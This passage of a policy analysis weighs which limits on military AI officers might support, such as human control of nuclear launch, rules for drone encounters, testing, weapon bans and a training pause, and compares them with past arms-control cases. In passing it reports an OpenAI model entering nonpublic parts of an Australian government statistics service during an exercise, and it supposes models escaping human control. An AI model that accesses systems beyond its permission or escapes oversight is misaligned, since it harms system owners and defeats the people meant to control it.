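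On December 2 the NSA publicly urged a faster move to encryption that resists the new attacks, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. The companies welcomed the warning. A desire to protect the public explains the agency's decision, because every system that switches becomes harder to break, and an agency that only wanted to read other people's messages would have kept quiet.

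The NSA probably had both motives, since each gives it a reason to keep the methods from China and from criminals. The motives would lead to different behavior if foreign defenders needed the details to repair their systems, or if another government offered a limit that also bound the NSA. Until something like that happens, the request is better evidence that a defense agency will restrict dangerous knowledge than that it will accept limits on itself. The request is also narrow, since it covers one use of AI and would not slow the training of general models.

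The NSA's role may be broader. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He gives no reasons for those decisions and finds it unclear why officials keep this oversight quiet. If officials acted partly out of fear of losing control of a model, the oversight would be the most important restraint any defense establishment has imposed on advanced AI. It would be an ordinary security measure if they feared only theft.

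Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the same research. He said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when Chinese models were by some estimates only 90 days behind. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, defended the government's right to decide, calling encryption a special case.

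The request can't be credited to uniformed leaders. Although a serving officer has always headed the NSA, none of these accounts identifies who made the request, and VandeHei attributes it to the Trump administration.

### China's military and American allies

China's military has criticized American military AI more sharply than any American officer has. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a defense ministry spokesman, warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to a world like the one in *The Terminator*. A spokesman's attack on a rival is weak evidence of what his own military would give up. Chinese military journals are better evidence because their authors write for colleagues. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of their articles in 2024 and found experts worried that poor data, vulnerable networks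 and unreliable systems could make AI dangerous to the forces using it. Many wanted to fix these problems so that the military could use more AI, much as Kane and Chaudhry do in the United States.

Allied governments have accepted more rules while buying similar tools. Britain's defense ministry said in 2022 that weapons that identify and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" were unacceptable. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in Spain, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, endorsed nonbinding principles. The United States and China declined. NATO had bought a version of Maven the year before for the headquarters of its top commander, who is always an American officer. Civilian ministers made most of these commitments, and their militaries may be less keen on them. The Finnish officers surveyed in 2025 mostly wanted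 AI used as widely as possible.

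## Argument by analogy: which AI limits military interests would support

Serving American officers have said little in public about limits on AI, apart from insisting that people make nuclear decisions and give final approval for strikes. Any forecast of what other limits they would accept has to rely on how officers responded to limits on older weapons. The comparison works only where a limit on AI would have much the same advantages and drawbacks for officers as the earlier limit did.

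The predictions below use the same five-step scale as the historical cases. They assume that each limit would also bind China, except for the testing rule, which a country could adopt alone.

| Limit on AI | Predicted position of the chiefs | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Supported | Bans on weapons that few officers wanted, as in Antarctica |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous systems | Supported | Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 |
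| Mandatory testing before fielding | Accepted with conditions | Safeguards of 1963 and 1995 |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Opposed | Landmine convention, 1997 |
| Pause or cap on training the most capable models | Opposed, unless it comes with verification and safeguards | Comprehensive test ban, 1963 and 1995 |

### Human control of nuclear launch

A rule of human control requires a person to make any decision to use a nuclear weapon. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over that decision. Britain and France have made similar commitments, as Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

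The rule keeps the decision inside the chain of command and guards against accidents. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, and an automatic response would have left him no chance to report the error. The rule also takes no program away from any service. General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said in 2016 that the new B-21 bomber would carry a crew because "I like the man in the loop."

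The main reason for a military to resist limits on AI in nuclear decisions is fear that a surprise attack would kill the country's leaders before they could order a reply. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to address this. By most accounts, if it detected an attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Horowitz therefore expects a country's attitude to depend on how sure it is that its weapons would survive a first strike. American officials are fairly sure theirs would, and have shown little enthusiasm for AI in nuclear decisions. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan have more reason to want it, and Russia has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers with nuclear weapons. We can therefore be much more confident that American officers would support limits than that officers in these countries would.

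Officers' support for the rule is weak evidence of what they would give up, because the rule matches what they already do. A ban on AI in early warning would be a harder test. Software that recognized a missile launch sooner could give a president more minutes to think, and General Anthony Cotton wanted AI to sort warning data when he headed Strategic Command. But there is no large record of real nuclear attacks to train such software on, so it would have to learn from simulations. Officers would have to weigh their fear of accidents against their wish for more time.

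The prediction would be wrong if a serving chief asked for automatic retaliation while American missile submarines could still hide at sea. If officers lost interest in the rule because submarines had become easy to track, Horowitz's explanation would be right.

### Encounters between autonomous systems

Suppose an American drone boat has orders to hold its course near a disputed reef, and a Chinese drone boat has orders to block any vessel that comes within 500 meters. Both work as designed, and they collide. Each government then has to guess whether the other intended the collision.

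To reduce this danger, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They took the 1972 naval agreement as a model. Their version could include:

- rules of the road for autonomous ships and aircraft
- notice before a military sends such systems into a disputed area
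- consultation between the two militaries, possibly with a hotline.

They also suggested that militaries could mark vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous the vehicles are and, separately, that governments could close some areas to them.

Commanders who fear losing control of their forces have good reason to want such rules. A vehicle that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to stop, even if the two governments have agreed to a cease-fire. The paper compares this with the Battle of New Orleans, which American and British troops fought because they had not heard that negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

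This is the closest of the five parallels, but it has weak points. The navies of 1972 wanted to protect sailors and expensive ships, whereas a collision between two cheap drone boats kills nobody, so admirals may care less about preventing one. The navies also corrected bad behavior by disciplining the pilot or captain responsible. New software could correct every vehicle of a type at once, but an admiral who explained the fault to a rival might reveal how the system works. The US Navy would probably oppose closed areas as strongly as it opposed Soviet proposals to keep naval exercises out of straits.

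Some Chinese officers have shown interest. In February 2020, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the People's Liberation Army called for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement. But the existing US-China rules for ships and aircraft have worked poorly, so a similar agreement on drones is less promising.

The prediction would be wrong if the Navy rejected rules that left its patrol routes and intelligence collection alone. It would also count against the prediction if admirals never raised drone collisions at their yearly meetings with China.

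### The channel with Beijing and its negotiators

Washington and Beijing's commitments so far are much looser than an incidents agreement. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to hold talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The two teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

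Later that month Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." SI stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI. In its account of the meeting, China added that AI "must be kept under human control."

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are better judged as confidence-building measures than as arms control, because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. She is right that the channel is not arms control, since it obliges neither country to stop doing anything.

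The November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi comes closer to a limit. They met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Later in the same interview he described a narrower agreement, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes both versions. The narrower one would not change American targeting, since a person already approves each strike. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

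Bessent and He are civilians who run economic policy. By contrast, the under secretary of the Navy led the delegation that negotiated the 1972 naval agreement, admirals ran its yearly reviews, and an Air Force general sat on the team that negotiated the missile treaties. The difference matters because the chiefs have been most supportive of limits that their own officers helped write, as in 1968. It also matters for the new channel's daily work, but public statements do not specify who will staff it or how serious an incident must be before a government reports it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. Nobody has said whether Washington would have to report it if a model did the same to a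 Chinese ministry.

A military channel might not work any better with China. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyberattacks and defenses could escalate before people understood what had happened. The article also cites skeptics, who point out that Chinese officials would not take American calls in February 2023 about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that low-ranking Chinese officers cannot respond until the top leadership decides what to say, which may take days. Civilians with access to Xi may therefore get an answer sooner than admirals would.

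Officers have a reason to back AI talks with China. Former American officials told Chow that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, much as New START inspections gave Strategic Command information about Russian missiles.

### Mandatory testing before fielding

A testing rule would bar a military from using an AI system until the system had passed specified tests. The Pentagon has such a rule for autonomous weapons, although civilian appointees can waive parts of it.

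Officers want equipment that works. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly forces after their crews trusted the system's faulty identification. Horowitz cites this as an example of too much faith in a machine. He also writes that AI is hard to fully validate, which is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Testing also protects officers from blame, which helps explain why officers at the war colleges trusted regulated systems more.

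In the CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre expect militaries to cut testing short if they think their rivals are doing so, especially just before and during a war. Officers would therefore probably ask for a wartime waiver of any testing requirement. They would probably also ask for money to pay testers, since without it each new trial would delay a program that a service wants.

The historical parallel is loose because the nuclear treaties restricted testing, whereas the AI limit would require it. Still, in 1963 and again in the 1990s, the chiefs demanded well-funded laboratories and continued checks on nuclear weapons, so they clearly valued proof that their weapons worked.

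Military officers would find an international testing standard harder to accept than a national rule, because it would also make a rival's weapons more reliable. They would have to decide whether an enemy system that might start a war by accident is worse than one that fights well. A planner who assumes the worst would probably keep the testing methods secret.

Officers and civilian hawks are most likely to differ on this limit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy puts speed first, and Horowitz can imagine a conflict between militaries reluctant to adopt unproven technology and governments in a hurry. The chiefs have been publicly silent about the pace, perhaps out of deference, which was also part of the reason the chiefs of 1963 supported the test ban. The prediction would be wrong if internal papers showed that the chiefs welcomed the 30-day deadline for new models or asked for fewer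 tests in peacetime.

### A ban on some autonomous weapons

Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and also systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Officers would probably treat the two prohibitions differently. An unpredictable weapon endangers the troops who launch it, so officers would lose little by giving it up.

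Militaries are less likely to support limits on a reliable weapon that attacks enemy soldiers, especially if it can keep working when jamming cuts the link to its operator. The nearest precedent is the landmine, which also kills without anyone choosing the victim. In 1997 the American chiefs refused to give up mines that they had no substitute for, and European armies near Russia have since taken mines back. Limits on submarine warfare also failed. Before the First World War, the rules for attacking merchant ships required a submarine to surface, which exposed it to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

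Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the treaty on certain conventional weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favor of binding rules and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. But the conference decides by consensus, so one country can block a text. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate," according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," and left open whether it would be binding. Løvold, who favors a treaty, blames Russia and the United States for weakening the drafts.

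The landmine precedent would suggest this outcome, but the delegations spoke for their governments, so it does not show what the chiefs advised. The prediction would fail if serving chiefs endorsed a ban on a reliable weapon of this kind while Russia or China kept theirs. If the chiefs opposed even a ban limited to weapons that nobody can control, low usefulness and fear of accidents would matter less to them than the older cases suggest.

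### A pause or cap on training the most capable models

A pause would temporarily stop companies from training models beyond some level of ability or computing power, and a cap would fix that level. No armed service trains these models, so a pause would leave every service's own programs in place, much as a cap on another service's bombers would. An officer who feared that a future model might escape human control would have another reason to want a pause.

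The reasons against it are stronger. Commanders already use these models to find targets, and a rival that kept training in secret might gain an advantage in many kinds of warfare at once. The chiefs have also disliked limits on future technology. In 1971 Admiral Thomas Moorer objected to banning missile defenses that nobody had yet invented.

The comprehensive test ban is the most useful comparison, because the chiefs accepted it only once it mostly restricted other countries. By analogy, they would become more open to a cap on AI training once the United States was well ahead and further training added little, but a rival that was behind would then have the least reason to sign.

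The chiefs would also ask for something in return. Each safeguard of 1963 has a plausible equivalent.

| Safeguard in 1963 | Possible equivalent in a training pause |
|---|---|
| Underground nuclear tests | Continued use and improvement of existing models |
| Up-to-date laboratories | Public money for the research that the pause allows |
| Readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere | Data centers that can restart training at short notice |
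| Better detection of Soviet cheating | Inspection and surveillance of foreign data centers |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground testing, so weapons development continued. An AI pause that exempted secret government training would likewise remove the public race but leave much of the danger.

No government has put a pause in AI development on the agenda for the US-China dialogue. Bessent has said the dialogue will cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), but he also wants American companies to keep their lead.

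Two observations would count against the prediction. If serving chiefs endorsed a pause that bound only American companies, that would mean they feared the technology more than they feared China. If they refused a verified pause that bound China and came with all four safeguards, that would mean no bargain like the one in 1963 was available.

### Objections to the analogy

AI is a general-purpose technology built by private companies, more like the computer or the engine than a missile, so a treaty cannot count it the way it counts missile launchers. This is a strong objection to limiting AI as a whole but a weak one to limiting particular uses. Governments can agree on who launches nuclear weapons or how a drone boat behaves without defining AI at all. The Chemical Weapons Convention also dealt with an industry that makes ordinary products, and it sent inspectors into chemical plants. A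 training cap cannot single out military uses, because the same model may write software and choose targets.

Militaries are also eager customers, as the Finnish survey showed. A defender of the analogy can answer that American civilians, not the chiefs, set the current pace, and that militaries are often slow to trust new equipment. But being slow to trust equipment is different from supporting a limit on it. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones because the muzzle-loaders were familiar. He expects trust in AI to catch up with its real performance as people gain experience. If so, officers' caution about unproven systems will fade as the systems improve, leaving only motives such as fear of accidents and retaliation to support a limit.

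Compliance is hard to verify because nobody can see a weapon's software from outside. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, lying is also easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. This matters less for rules about encounters, because each side can watch how the other's drones behave. It also matters less for nuclear launch, because a country that wants human control for its own safety would keep it even if a rival cheated.

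Military support for a training pause may depend entirely on verification. In the earlier worked example, a modest risk of secret cheating was enough to turn an officer against a ban. Large data centers are hard to hide, but an inspector who finds one still has to learn what its computers are doing. Chinese organizations can also rent computing power in other countries, which inspections limited to China would miss. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this practice in November 2026.

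Political appointees can overrule or remove a cautious officer, and General Royal Allison lost his post because of a senator. None of the US-China understandings on AI went to the Senate, so the chiefs lacked the leverage they are usually said to have when a president needs their endorsement to win a treaty vote. Officers keep some influence because commanders decide how much to rely on a system and can insist on more checks than the rules require. This could make operations safer, but it would not produce an agreement with another country.

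Finally, a military that backs restraint may want control for itself. The National Security Agency's reported request on cryptography may be a recent example. Officers in authoritarian states may also have a personal motive. Horowitz argues that rulers who distrust their armies may see AI as a way to depend on fewer soldiers, so a general who insists on human control may be defending his own position.

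A military's selfish motive for supporting a limit matters less than whether the limit binds its own forces. Soviet admirals wanted the 1972 agreement partly to raise their navy's standing, but the rules still bound their ships. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, has proposed that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems, which would bind both armed forces. A pause on company research would not bind the military if it let a defense agency continue the same work.
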